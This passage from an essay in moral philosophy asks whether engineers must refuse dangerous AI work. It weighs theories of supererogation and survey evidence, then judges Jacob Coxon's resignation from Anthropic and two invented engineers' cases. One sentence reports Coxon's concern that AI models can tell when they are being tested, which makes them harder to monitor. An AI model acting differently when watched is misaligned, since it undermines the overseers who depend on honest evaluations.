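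York concludes that there is no fixed amount of loss beyond which duty stops. He describes villagers who take turns keeping watch and have agreed that whoever sees attackers will blow a horn. Blowing it puts the guard's life at the greatest risk, but York argues that she must do it even if attacks come every few nights. In another case, loosely based on Chernobyl, only one worker at a failing nuclear plant can find the switch that would prevent a disaster and save millions. York thinks it plausible that the worker must go in, though he will probably die.

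He thinks a demand is unreasonable when the reasons for bearing the loss are too weak. For example, nobody has to die to give everyone in the world a free latte. His two cases have features that the engineer's lacks. The guard made an agreement and benefits from it on the nights when others keep watch, and the worker is the only person who can help and is fairly sure to succeed.

On York's view, then, the judge should ask what each new sacrifice would achieve, and the engineer's sacrifices will usually achieve less as time passes. In the month after she refuses, she knows the programme's plans and who could change them. Five years later, those plans are out of date and most of those people have moved on. By then, asking her to risk prison again would need a much better reason than the one that led her to refuse.

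## Decide whether refusal is required, expected or only admirable

Suppose the judge decides that refusing is the best thing the engineer could do. It would save 40 expected lives, it violates no moral constraint, and her loss, though heavy, is smaller than theirs. It then seems odd to say that she may knowingly do something worse. But if she may not, the same reasoning makes every best act a duty, and nobody can go beyond duty in the way Urmson's soldier seemed to. Philosophers call this the paradox of supererogation. The judge's answer determines which verdicts are available.

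### Why the best act might not be required

In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Muñoz traces the paradox to the principle that an option is obligatory if there is more reason to choose it than any alternative. Some philosophers accept this principle and conclude that nothing is supererogatory. Pybus came close to that conclusion in 1982, and *Must We Be Perfect* (2020) makes a more recent case against supererogation. If the principle is true, the engineer must refuse whenever refusing is best, no matter how many people she would save.

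Others, including Michael Slote, have suggested that people need only do well enough. Suppose an act is good enough if it is at most 50 lives worse than the best one available. The engineer may then join, because refusing would save only 40 lives, but she would have to refuse if it saved 51. This rule ignores what she would lose by refusing. Even if she had an equally good job offer elsewhere and would lose nothing, it would still let her join and leave 40 people to die. Muñoz objects that such rules permit acts that are bad for no reason.

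Another view holds that some reasons make an act worth choosing without requiring it. The beauty of a garden, for example, is a reason to visit but never obliges anyone to go. If all reasons to help strangers are like this, helping is always optional, and refusal becomes more admirable as more lives are at stake but never becomes a duty. Dorsey and Archer have both objected that such a view would also permit someone to let a stranger die when a rescue would take almost no effort.

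Muñoz's own answer relies on prerogatives, which have weight and can justify an act without counting in its favour. On his principle, an act is obligatory only if the reasons for it outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for each alternative. So if the condemned engineer's M is 100, she may join, though refusing is still the better act.

The table compares these answers in three situations. The prerogatives row uses an M of 100, and the last row adds a limit on required sacrifice, set at death.

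| View | Refusing saves 1 life and she loses nothing | Refusing saves 40 lives and she dies | Refusing saves a million lives and she dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best act is always required | Required | Required | Required |
| An act may be up to 50 lives worse than the best | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Reasons to help never require anything | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Reasons and prerogatives | Required | Optional | Required |
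| Reasons and prerogatives, with a ceiling | Required | Optional | Optional |

The last two rows fit ordinary judgements best, since they make an effortless rescue a duty but still count some sacrifices as heroic and not required. They differ only on the case of the million lives. Muñoz thinks a massive harm to oneself can justify declining a whole range of rescues, so a rescue need not become a duty because it would save two lives instead of one. But his account doesn't fix how much weight a prerogative has. If the weight is finite, the same refusal can be admirable but not required for one engineer and a duty for another who would save far more people.

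### Sacrifices that must not go to waste

So far the engineer has had two options, but people who resign usually have several ways of doing it. Joe Horton's all-or-nothing problem concerns choices of this kind. In his example, two people are trapped in a collapsing building. You can do nothing, hold open a small gap that lets one of them out, or hold open a larger gap that lets out both. Either rescue will crush your arms. Most people think that you may do nothing, and that it would be wrong to save only one, since you could save both without further injury.

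These judgements seem to imply that if you may save both or neither, and you are not going to save both, you ought to save neither. That would be an ugly result, because someone would die who could have lived.

Horton's solution is that a person who is willing to lose her arms is not permitted to save nobody, so she must save both. This gives a generous person a duty that a selfish person does not have. Muñoz keeps all the ordinary judgements and gives each option illustrative weights. Saving nobody has 1 unit of reason and 10 of prerogative, saving one has 5 units of reason and no prerogative, and saving both has 10 units of reason. Saving nobody is permitted because its total of 11 is more than 10, and saving one is wrong because 5 is less than 10. Saving one still has more reason behind it than saving nobody, so a wrong act can be better than a permitted one, which many philosophers had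 assumed was impossible.

Theron Pummer argues in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) that an act can be wrong and still permissible given what you are not going to do. You ought to save both people or neither, but if you are not going to save both, you may save one. Gordon-Solmon (2020) argues that you have no duty to give up your arms, but if you give them up, you have a duty to save both people, because your arms were the only interest of yours that could justify leaving anyone unsaved.

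Suppose an engineer already works on a dangerous programme, in a country where anyone who leaves the programme is imprisoned for twenty years. She has found a fault that could make the system much more dangerous. If she leaves and says nothing, she will save 4 expected lives. If she first reports the fault to a safety inspector who can halt the next test, she will save 40, and her sentence will be the same. She has forty years left to live, so prison would take half of her remaining life, which counts as 50 lives with an M of 100.

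| Option | Expected lives saved | Years in prison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | Permitted |
| Leave without a word | 4 | 20 | Wrong |
| Report the fault, then leave | 40 | 20 | Permitted, and best |

She may stay, since 50 is more than 40. But if she is going to prison anyway, her sentence doesn't justify giving up the other 36 lives. She may dread the inspector's questions or feel disloyal to her team, but neither loss is that large. If she still won't send the report, a friend should not tell her to stay at her desk. On Pummer's view she may leave quietly, which is better for everyone else than staying.

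Leaving quietly can become permissible if reporting the fault would lengthen her sentence. Muñoz argues that prerogatives are comparative, meaning that your loss can justify choosing one option over another only to the extent that the other would harm you more. If the report would add ten years, the extra loss counts as 25 lives, which is less than 36, so leaving quietly is still wrong. If it would add fifteen years, the extra loss counts as 37.5 lives, so she may leave without sending it.

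She needs to think about this before she leaves. The duty to report is conditional only while she could still avoid prison by staying. Once she is in her cell, she can write to the inspector without losing anything more, and her duty to write is as plain as the duty of the man at Singer's pond to wade in. Jacob Coxon used his resignation to explain publicly why he was leaving. The conditional duty doesn't always require publicity, however. An engineer who thinks that publishing the fault would help a rival government should tell the inspector rather than the newspapers.

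The engineer might also have to take confidential documents to prove that the fault exists. Muñoz discusses a case of Dorsey's in which you could beat up a stranger called Roy, take his money, and either buy a car or save ten lives through a charity. Dorsey thinks that you may attack Roy to save the ten, but not to get the car. If he is right, the engineer may be justified in taking documents to give to the inspector, but not in taking them to sell to make up for her lost salary. The good she could do with the documents justifies taking them only if she actually does it.

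### Expected but not required

The verdicts so far are all versions of "she must" or "she may". Everyday life also has a milder one. If a friend gives you a present and you don't thank her, you may not have broken a duty, but she can fairly think less of you. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons call acts like thanking her morally expected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on supererogation, they think that doing what others expect earns no praise and failing to do it deserves blame.

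An engineer's refusal might be expected in this sense if she has told her friends for years that she would never work on such a system, and has advised younger colleagues to turn down such jobs. If she then accepts one, they may feel let down even if they agree she was free to change her mind.

David Heyd, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, doubts that the category of expected but not required acts extends to heroism, because nobody can say that the soldier's leap was expected of him. It would be just as strange to tell someone that she had no duty to go to prison but was expected to. High stakes also cause trouble for the category. If some good acts are expected without being duties, some bad acts should be permissible, such as lingering over coffee in a restaurant while other people wait for a table. Heyd finds it hard to think of a vicious act that is permissible, since morality does not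 allow very bad conduct. So if the engineer's work would greatly increase the chance of a catastrophe, it would be absurd to call it merely disappointing. "Expected" seems most useful when neither her loss from refusing nor her effect on the danger is large.

### Wrong but not blameworthy

Suppose the condemned engineer's M is 10, so she must refuse to save 40 people, but she joins to escape the firing squad. Few of us would blame her. The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks that reluctance to blame someone does not show that she did nothing wrong. Blame depends partly on how hard it was to do better, but an act can be wrong even when doing better was very hard. He has used this distinction to defend demanding duties to help others.

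This verdict lets the judge weigh the size of the danger separately from the difficulty of refusing. Joining is much more seriously wrong if refusing would save a million people instead of 40, but a firing squad is no less frightening. The judge may think that a person should find more courage when more lives depend on it, but everyone's courage has limits.

Ordinary people also seem to separate obligation from blame. In one series of psychological experiments, whether someone was able to meet an obligation did not affect participants' judgements about whether she had it, but it strongly affected their judgements about whether she was to blame.

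Some critics reply that it means little to call an act wrong if nobody could fairly blame the person for it. But we sometimes excuse people without thinking that what they did was permissible. If a prisoner gives up his comrades' names under torture, we forgive him, but we would not say that he might as well have talked on the first day, and he would probably agree that he owes his comrades' families something.

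The engineer who joins to save her life is in a similar position. She may owe something to the people she has endangered, such as telling an inspector what she knows as soon as she can do so safely. Before she decides, though, telling her that people will forgive her doesn't help, because she is asking what she ought to do. She is also easier to forgive than the engineer who would lose only her career. Unemployment is a hardship, but it doesn't overwhelm people's judgement as the prospect of execution can, and an engineer who risks only her job usually has weeks to think.

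### Dropping the line between right and wrong

The utilitarian philosopher Alastair Norcross would stop asking whether refusal is required. He thinks acts are only better or worse than one another, and that once we know how much better one act is than another, there is no further fact about which one morality demands. A utilitarian who requires the best possible act must say it is wrong to save 39 people when you could have saved 40. Norcross thinks a lower requirement would be just as arbitrary.

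On this scalar view, the judge can say only that refusing is better than joining by 40 lives, less whatever the engineer loses. If more lives are at stake, refusing is better by a larger amount, but it never becomes a duty. Nothing is supererogatory either, since there is no duty to go beyond. The view therefore avoids Ellis's question about why a threshold should fall at one number and not another.

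It also doesn't answer the engineer's question. One critic compares morality on Norcross's view to a doctor who describes each treatment and its likely results, then always leaves the choice to the patient. That is a good way to treat an adult deciding about her own life. But suppose the patient is an unconscious child who will almost certainly live with an operation and die without one. If the parents hesitate, it isn't enough for the doctor to tell them that operating would be better. The engineer is more like the parents than the adult patient, since nearly all the lives at risk are other people's.

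We can accept that there is no sharp line and still make demands. A parent may tell a child that she must tidy her room and must not play on the railway, and mean both, though the second "must" is much stronger. Similarly, the judge could say that the engineer must refuse, with a strength that depends on how many people she would save and how much she would lose. Near the point where her loss balances the lives saved, a graded answer may be more honest than a firm yes or no.

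### People who said they had no choice

Many people who have made great sacrifices say that they couldn't have done anything else. If they mean that they had a duty, their testimony is some evidence that morality can require such sacrifices. It may deserve weight because most of us, philosophers included, fall well short of virtue. Our beliefs about how much morality requires may therefore be conveniently mild, and people of outstanding goodness might be able to correct them. But we identify such people largely by their sacrifices, so relying on their testimony already assumes that sacrifice is a mark of goodness.

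Archer thinks their reports instead express what Bernard Williams called practical necessity. A person considers her options and finds that she cannot choose some of them, although nothing physically prevents her, because she could not do so and remain true to what she cares about most. She can still think that other people would do nothing wrong by choosing differently. An engineer might find that she can't sign the contract and still not think that her friend has to turn it down.

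Archer concludes from this that if the refuser could not have lived with the alternative, refusing may not have been a sacrifice from her point of view, and that philosophers are wrong to think supererogation has to involve one. This creates a puzzle for anyone using the multiplier. If a conscientious engineer loses nothing by refusing, she has a duty to refuse, while an indifferent colleague with the same job and prospects is free to accept. That would put a heavier duty on people for having a conscience. The judge can avoid this by measuring only the losses both would bear, such as income, work and years of freedom.

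Some people think that exceptional people have real duties that others don't. Jewish scholars have long disagreed about acts that go "beyond the line of law", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that Maimonides held them to be obligatory for a pious few at most. But the entry also raises a problem for any duty that applies to one person and not to others. If the engineer's own conviction creates the duty, it is hard to see why the duty would still bind her once the conviction fades. If something else about her creates it, such as what she has learned about the system, everyone who has learned the same thing has the same duty. When a refuser says she had to do it, the judge should therefore ask what she knew.

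Feeling that one had no choice is not a reliable guide by itself to whether refusal is required. An engineer who refuses to join the programme and one who joins to protect his country may both sincerely say they had no choice, but they can't both be right about what morality requires of people in their position.

### What people say when researchers ask them

Philosophers who think that refusal can't be required often appeal to what most people believe. Bruder and Tanyi (2014), in *Overdemanding Consequentialism*, tested whether people really find the demands of consequentialism unreasonable. In one of their scenarios, a newly qualified civil engineer can either go to an African country to build an orphanage, which won't be built without him, or take a job that a friend offers him at home. The job at home gets more tempting across versions of the scenario, until it is the position he has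 always dreamed of and would make him financially secure.

The participants were 143 students and staff at a German university. Each read four versions of one of four scenarios and said what they would do, what the thing to do was overall, and what morality demanded. The more tempting the self-interested option was, the more people thought it was the thing to do overall. But even in the most demanding versions, fewer than half thought so on average across the four scenarios. The highest figure was 63 per cent, for keeping a large inheritance rather than giving it to a charity fighting deadly diseases. Fewer than 28 per cent thought both that the self-interested option was the thing to do and that morality did not demand the sacrifice.

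People may be more generous with imaginary money than real money, so Bruder and Tanyi also ran an experiment in which 357 participants divided €100 between themselves and a UNICEF vaccination programme. The researchers carried out one randomly chosen participant's decision. Some participants first believed they had earned the money and listed what they might spend it on. On average, this group said it would be reasonable to keep a little under €60, and that they would actually keep €67.50. Across the whole experiment, participants thought morality allowed them to keep only about €26.

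Tanyi and Bruder (2014), in *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, then surveyed 1,001 people who roughly matched the German population in age, gender and education. In the most demanding versions, fewer than 55 per cent thought the self-interested choice was the thing to do, and fewer than 29 per cent also thought morality did not demand the other choice.

These results count against the claim that nearly everybody rejects demanding moral theories, but they do not show that most people think sacrifice is a duty. Participants had to choose which of two acts was morally required and could not answer that neither was. Someone who thinks that building the orphanage would be admirable but optional would probably have chosen the orphanage. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, an online guide, holds that people see large sacrifices for strangers as good but not required, and notes that few people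 donate a spare kidney. The low donation rate is weak evidence too, because people often fail to do what they believe they should.

The larger survey also contained a scenario much closer to the engineer's. An employee has to decide whether to recommend a factory in Ethiopia whose waste would badly pollute scarce groundwater, and would be promoted for recommending it. So few participants sided with self-interest that Tanyi and Bruder left the scenario out of their main analysis. We would expect this if people think it is worse to harm others for the sake of a career than to decline to help them. But giving up a promotion is also much easier than giving up a career, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

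Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2014) gave participants dilemmas in which they could save five people from their own country only by dying themselves. More than 90 per cent agreed that sacrificing oneself was the moral course, but few endorsed doing it, apart from those who felt that their identity was bound up with their country's. "The moral course" could mean either the best act or the required one, so this too leaves open whether people thought they had a duty. It does suggest that a refuser's feeling of having no choice can come from loyalty to a group as well as from a judgement about duty.

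### Whether larger numbers change people's minds

Most experiments on large numbers concern killing. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, varied how many people a killing would save. Some participants had to answer quickly or while doing another task. Psychologists had thought that accepting one death to save five took mental effort. Trémolière and Bonnefon found that it could become effortless when one death saved, for example, 500 people. So the feeling that numbers matter may not depend on careful calculation.

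In *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015), Guy Kahane argues that ordinary morality already allows emergencies to override its rules, and suggests that most people would push a man off a footbridge to save a thousand lives. People can accept this without being consequentialists, who believe they must always do the most good. Experiments on such dilemmas fit threshold deontology quite well, but the victim is somebody else. *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (2015) reports three experiments, with participants from different cultural groups, in which people thought it more appropriate to sacrifice oneself than to sacrifice another person. But people can think self-sacrifice is appropriate without thinking it is required.

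Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. In one group of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called human extinction bad, and the group's average answer to whether they had a moral obligation to prevent it was 5.69 on a scale from 1 to 7. The question did not mention any personal loss, so the result shows only that people accept such a duty in general.

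The researchers also asked people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Among the British participants who ranked these in that order from best to worst, only 23 per cent thought the difference between the second and third was larger than the difference between the first and second. This rose to 77 per cent when the survey described a long and extremely happy future for the survivors. A judge who adds trillions of future people to the engineer's 40 lives is therefore relying on a consideration that most people do not think of until prompted.

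Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tested whether making the stakes clearer changes what people want society to do (*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 2026). In one American group, the typical participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be 30 per cent before preventing it became the top priority. In an experiment with 1,000 people, half first considered a threat to a city of one million. This made the stakes of extinction more vivid, and the typical threshold fell from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Yet their choices between reducing extinction risks and spending on things like healthcare and schools hardly changed.

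People may therefore be persuaded by the multiplication that makes refusal a duty without changing their priorities. They may not really accept it, or they may accept it and fail to follow it through. The judge cannot learn from a survey which response is better. Ellis doubted that agreement alone could justify a threshold, and Berkey suspects that comfortable people's feelings about sacrifice are unreliable. Bruder and Tanyi reply that anyone who objects to a theory because people find it too demanding is already relying on such feelings, and so should care whether people have them.

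*Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs* (2025) comes closest to the calculation behind the multiplier M. People's willingness to help in everyday situations depended mainly on the benefit of helping and their own loss, and people who were more sensitive to punishment gave more weight to the loss. But the study measured what people would choose, not what they are morally permitted to choose, which is what M concerns.

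A more useful experiment would describe an engineer who is asked to build a dangerous system and let participants say whether refusing is required, good but optional, or wrong. Researchers could vary whether she would lose her career, her freedom or her life, and whether refusing would save forty people or forty million. The point at which most answers changed would roughly indicate the M that people apply to others. It would not show that this M is correct, but it would help a judge decide how much to blame someone who joined, since it is hard to blame people severely for missing a standard that almost nobody around them had heard of.

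## Three refusals judged from start to finish

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon was leaving the industry.

Ruth and Tomas, two invented engineers, have much more to lose by refusing than Coxon did. Ruth's government will imprison her for ten years if she disobeys an order to work on a dangerous AI system. Tomas's government will probably kill him for the same offence. Suppose that each of the three refusals saves 40 expected lives, the figure given earlier for an engineer whose replacement does 95 per cent of her work. The number is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many lives, if any, Coxon's resignation saved.

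### What Coxon did and what he lost

Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that can improve itself, though he did not accuse them of faking their concern for safety. According to AFP's *'Gambling with our lives': AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026), he had considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two, and he thinks its efforts are genuine. But he believes no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans unless governments intervene or developers slow down together.

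He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future because companies under pressure to race cut corners and because AI models are getting harder to monitor now that they can tell when researchers are testing them.

He also hoped to change what other people did. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the technology blogger paddo quotes his suggestion that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving what the models can do.

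Coxon says he had been at Anthropic for four months, too short a time for any of his equity to vest, though some critics say it was only six weeks. Mills does not say how much the equity he gave up was worth, but Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming for a stock market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and presumably kept their shares. But Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, and someone with his experience can probably find well-paid work outside AI.

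Suppose his loss was 0.05 of a life. For a man of 27 who can expect to live another fifty years, that equals two and a half years, which is probably an overestimate, since few people would accept a one-in-twenty chance of dying to keep a job they had held for four months. But it is better to overstate his loss than to understate it, because if he had a duty to leave at this figure, he also had one at any smaller figure.

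### The colleagues who stayed

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both work on safety at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept their jobs. Hubinger wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. AFP reports that he considers the risk from current models low.

According to Marks, the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's systems. He wrote that he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will reduce the chance of extinction.

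On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies should pace AI development without halting it. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. From these statements, paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in control. Stanciuc is more sympathetic, and describes a trap in which everyone thinks the risk is real but nobody thinks they can stop alone without giving the lead to whoever worries least.

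On either reading, people with much the same estimate of the danger made opposite choices. Both choices can be consistent with that estimate, because each employee has to decide what his own departure would change. Coxon helped to train new models, while Marks looks for ways to make them safer. If Marks is good at his job, his leaving might increase the danger.

But his reason for staying deserves the same scrutiny as Coxon's reason for leaving. Suppose a safety researcher's work prevents 800 expected deaths, and someone else would do 95 per cent of it if she left. Then by staying she prevents 40 expected deaths, not 800. And if the plan is for each generation of AI to align the next, her success may encourage the company to build the next one sooner.

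Some people who take the danger seriously have gone to work for AI companies. Carlsmith had led a team that studied, among other things, how soon powerful AI might arrive and how badly it might turn out. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. Someone in that job can at least claim to influence how the models behave.

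A pretraining researcher can't easily use Marks's or Carlsmith's reason. He would have to argue instead that the most careful company should stay ahead. Anthropic relied on a version of this argument in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. Coxon had evidently heard the argument often. He told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

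### Judging his resignation

Coxon accused the companies of gambling with our lives, so he seems to have had in mind a constraint against endangering people as well as a wish to help. He would probably have objected to the work even if leaving had changed nothing, since he thinks private companies shouldn't make this decision by themselves.

There is a good case for such a constraint if Hubinger's estimate is right. But Hubinger also thinks today's models are fairly safe, and Coxon was helping to make models that might lead to dangerous ones later. Anyone who thinks the constraint applies can conclude without further argument that Coxon had a duty to leave, and that the pretraining researchers who stayed had the same duty.

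If no constraint applies, the judgment depends on what his leaving would change. Losing one researcher after four months probably did Anthropic little harm. The publicity may have mattered far more. His first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning, had reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, about 1 million.

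Those earlier figures are better for judging Coxon's duty, because he had to decide before he knew how many people would read his posts. He did prepare for attention. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his posts appeared. But paddo attributes most of the posts' reach to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon said, and Coxon could hardly have counted on them.

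A large audience does not by itself make anyone safer, either. Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting his bill to suspend AI development when Coxon resigned. Anthropic later delayed its next model, but AI workers had already published a letter in July asking for help in pacing development. It is very hard to tell how much Coxon's resignation added.

On the rough figures used earlier, that delay would save about 1.4 million lives in expectation. If Coxon deserves a thousandth of the credit, his share is 1,400 lives, 35 times the illustrative figure of 40. If he deserves no credit and Anthropic quickly found someone just as good, his share is close to zero.

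With 40 expected lives at stake, he had to leave. His own loss was 0.05 of a life, which counts as half a life if M, the multiplier on a person's own loss, is 10, and as five lives if M is 100. He would have been permitted to stay only if M were at least 800. The stakes-sensitivity principle gives the same answer, because his loss was comparatively minor.

So his resignation was probably not heroic in the strict sense, which requires great personal sacrifice. But people can do their duty admirably, and very few of his colleagues did what he did.

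The all-or-nothing cases suggest that Coxon was right to coordinate the publicity, though sceptics complained about it. He was going to lose his equity whether he explained himself or not, so leaving quietly would have wasted most of what he could achieve by going. But he can't yet say that he has given enough, because Cullity's limit protects only people whose total losses are substantial, and his loss of 0.05 of a life is not. If a few months of campaigning would save another 40 expected lives, he ought to campaign.

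### Two invented refusals

Ruth has about forty years left to live, so ten years in prison would take a quarter of them. Prison would also end her career, which adds 0.05 and brings her total loss to 0.3 of a life.

The government's order doesn't change what the work may do to other people. If the work would wrong them, Ruth must refuse, although the officials who threaten her would share the blame if she gave in. If no constraint applies, her loss counts as three lives with an M of 10 and as 30 with an M of 100. Both are less than 40, so on either figure she has a duty to go to prison.

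That verdict is severe, and it is less secure than Coxon's. Ruth is allowed to avoid prison if M is 133 or more, or if M is 100 and refusing saves 30 lives instead of 40. The verdict also assumes that she has only two options. Suppose she could obey the order but persuade her superiors to let her search for faults in the system, which would save 15 expected lives without harming her. Refusing would then save only 25 more lives than fault-finding. With an M of 100, her loss still counts as 30, so she is allowed to choose the fault-finding job. She is not allowed to do the job as ordered, because she could save 15 lives by asking for different work. With an M of 10, she must still refuse.

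If Tomas refuses, there is a 90% chance that the regime will kill him and a 10% chance that it will imprison him for life, so his expected loss is close to one whole life. His case is much like that of the earlier engineer who faced execution. He must refuse if M is 10, though hardly anyone would blame him for joining, and he may join if M is 100.

Tomas's break-even M is 40, which is within the range that people seriously defend, so the parity argument matters more for him than for Ruth or Coxon. Anyone who thinks it permissible to kill one innocent person to save 30 must say that Tomas has to refuse.

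If the work wrongs other people, many deontologists will say that Tomas has to refuse and accept death. Lord Coleridge took that view of the sailors who killed the cabin boy. But it is much harder to be sure that Tomas would break a moral constraint by joining, because he would add slightly to a risk that everyone shares rather than kill a particular person. Anyone who is unsure should hesitate to tell him that he must die rather than join.

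### The verdicts

| View | Coxon loses 0.05 of a life | Ruth loses 0.3 | Tomas loses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Required | Required | Required |
| M of 10 | Required | Required | Required |
| M that rises with the loss, up to 30 | Required | Required | Required |
| M of 100 | Required | Required | Optional |
| Cost ceiling at probable death, with M of 10 or 100 below it | Required | Required | Optional |
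| Limited aggregation with ex ante claims | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Scalar view | Better, never required | Better, never required | Better, never required |
| Constraint, if the work wrongs others | Required | Required | Required |

Every row except the last concerns the duty to help. Where the verdict is "optional", refusing is still the better act on most of these views, and a constraint could make it a duty.

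People who accept very different multipliers agree about Coxon and Ruth and disagree only about Tomas. As M rises, refusing becomes his duty, but by a margin of only ten lives. People disagree much more deeply about whether to add up small chances or to measure each person's claim ex ante, by their chance of benefiting before anyone knows the outcome.

Each refusal improves everyone's chance of survival by about five in a billion. For someone with fifty years left, that adds about eight seconds of expected life. If each person's claim to so small a benefit is too weak to count, it would have been permissible for Coxon to stay even if resigning would have meant only a tedious afternoon of paperwork. It seems more natural to conclude that small risks of death count for something when they fall on everyone, though some people will accept that he could have stayed.

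### Changing one input at a time

The table depends on a single estimate of what a refusal achieves. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the three losses the same.

| Change | Expected lives saved | Required if M is 10 | Required if M is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | All three | Coxon, Ruth |
| Replacement does 97 per cent of the work, not 95 | 24 | All three | Coxon |
| Replacement does 99.5 per cent | 4 | Coxon, Ruth | Nobody |
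| Nobody replaces the refuser | 800 | All three | All three |
| Probability of catastrophe is 1 per cent, not 10 | 4 | Coxon, Ruth | Nobody |
| Probability is 50 per cent | 200 | All three | All three |
| 100 trillion future people also count | 500,000 | All three | All three |
| Replacement adds a fifth more danger than the refuser would | −160 | Nobody | Nobody |

With an M of 100, a two-point change in the replacement's share is enough to flip Ruth's verdict, and nobody can estimate that share so precisely. With an M of 10, a tenfold error in either the replacement's share or the probability would not change Coxon's verdict, but both together would. Refusing would then save 0.4 expected lives and his loss counts as 0.5, so he may stay, but only narrowly.

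The verdict on Tomas can change in either direction, and it also depends on how likely the regime is to kill him. If it kills one refuser in four and lets the rest go, his expected loss is 0.25 of a life, and he must refuse even with an M of 100. A ceiling might still exempt him, if it applies to a one-in-four chance of death.

In the last row, where a more dangerous replacement is waiting, Coxon, Ruth and Tomas could have a duty to refuse only if a constraint forbade the work.

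On some views, these changes hardly affect the verdict. If there is a limit to what morality can require a person to sacrifice, and death exceeds it, Tomas may join whatever the other numbers are. On the ex ante view, nobody has to refuse even when the programme can find no replacement, because a refusal still improves each person's chance of survival by only one in ten million. Adding 100 trillion future people doesn't change this, since their claims are at least as weak and, on this view, claims can't be added together.

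Whether a constraint applies depends on the probability of catastrophe, not on the replacement. At 1 per cent, the refuser's own work would cause 80 expected deaths instead of 800. If the probability were small enough, the risk would look more like the ones that bus drivers impose.

### Where judgements go wrong

The judge should weigh Tomas's life against the 40 expected deaths his refusal would prevent, not against all 800 million expected deaths from the catastrophe. If the judge used the second number, which is 20 million times as large, Tomas would have to die even if his own life counted 100 million times as much as anyone else's.

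People make the same mistake about Anthropic's staff when they argue that anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate must resign. Perhaps many of them should, but the estimate alone isn't enough to show that. People make the opposite mistake when they call Coxon's resignation pointless because one man cannot stop AI. They are comparing his effect with the whole danger, but the comparison that matters is with what he gave up.

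Another mistake is to use the figure of 40 instead of 800 when the work would wrong people. An engineer can't excuse such work by saying that someone else would do 95 per cent of it anyway, just as a hired killer can't excuse a murder by saying that the client would have hired someone else.

Critics who dwell on Coxon's short stay at Anthropic also confuse two questions. If he was there for six weeks, he may have lost less and known less about the company, so we might admire him a little less and trust his account of its culture a little less. But how long he worked there doesn't affect whether the work is dangerous, and colleagues who had stayed agreed with him that it is.

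All three refusals save the same number of lives here, so the duty to refuse is weakest for Tomas, who gives up the most, and strongest for Coxon, though people are apt to treat the heaviest sacrifice as the clearest duty. Tomas can defend joining by pointing to what the regime would do to him if he refused. A pretraining researcher who shares Coxon's fears and has as little to lose has to show instead that leaving would change almost nothing, or that his company really does make the rest of us safer.
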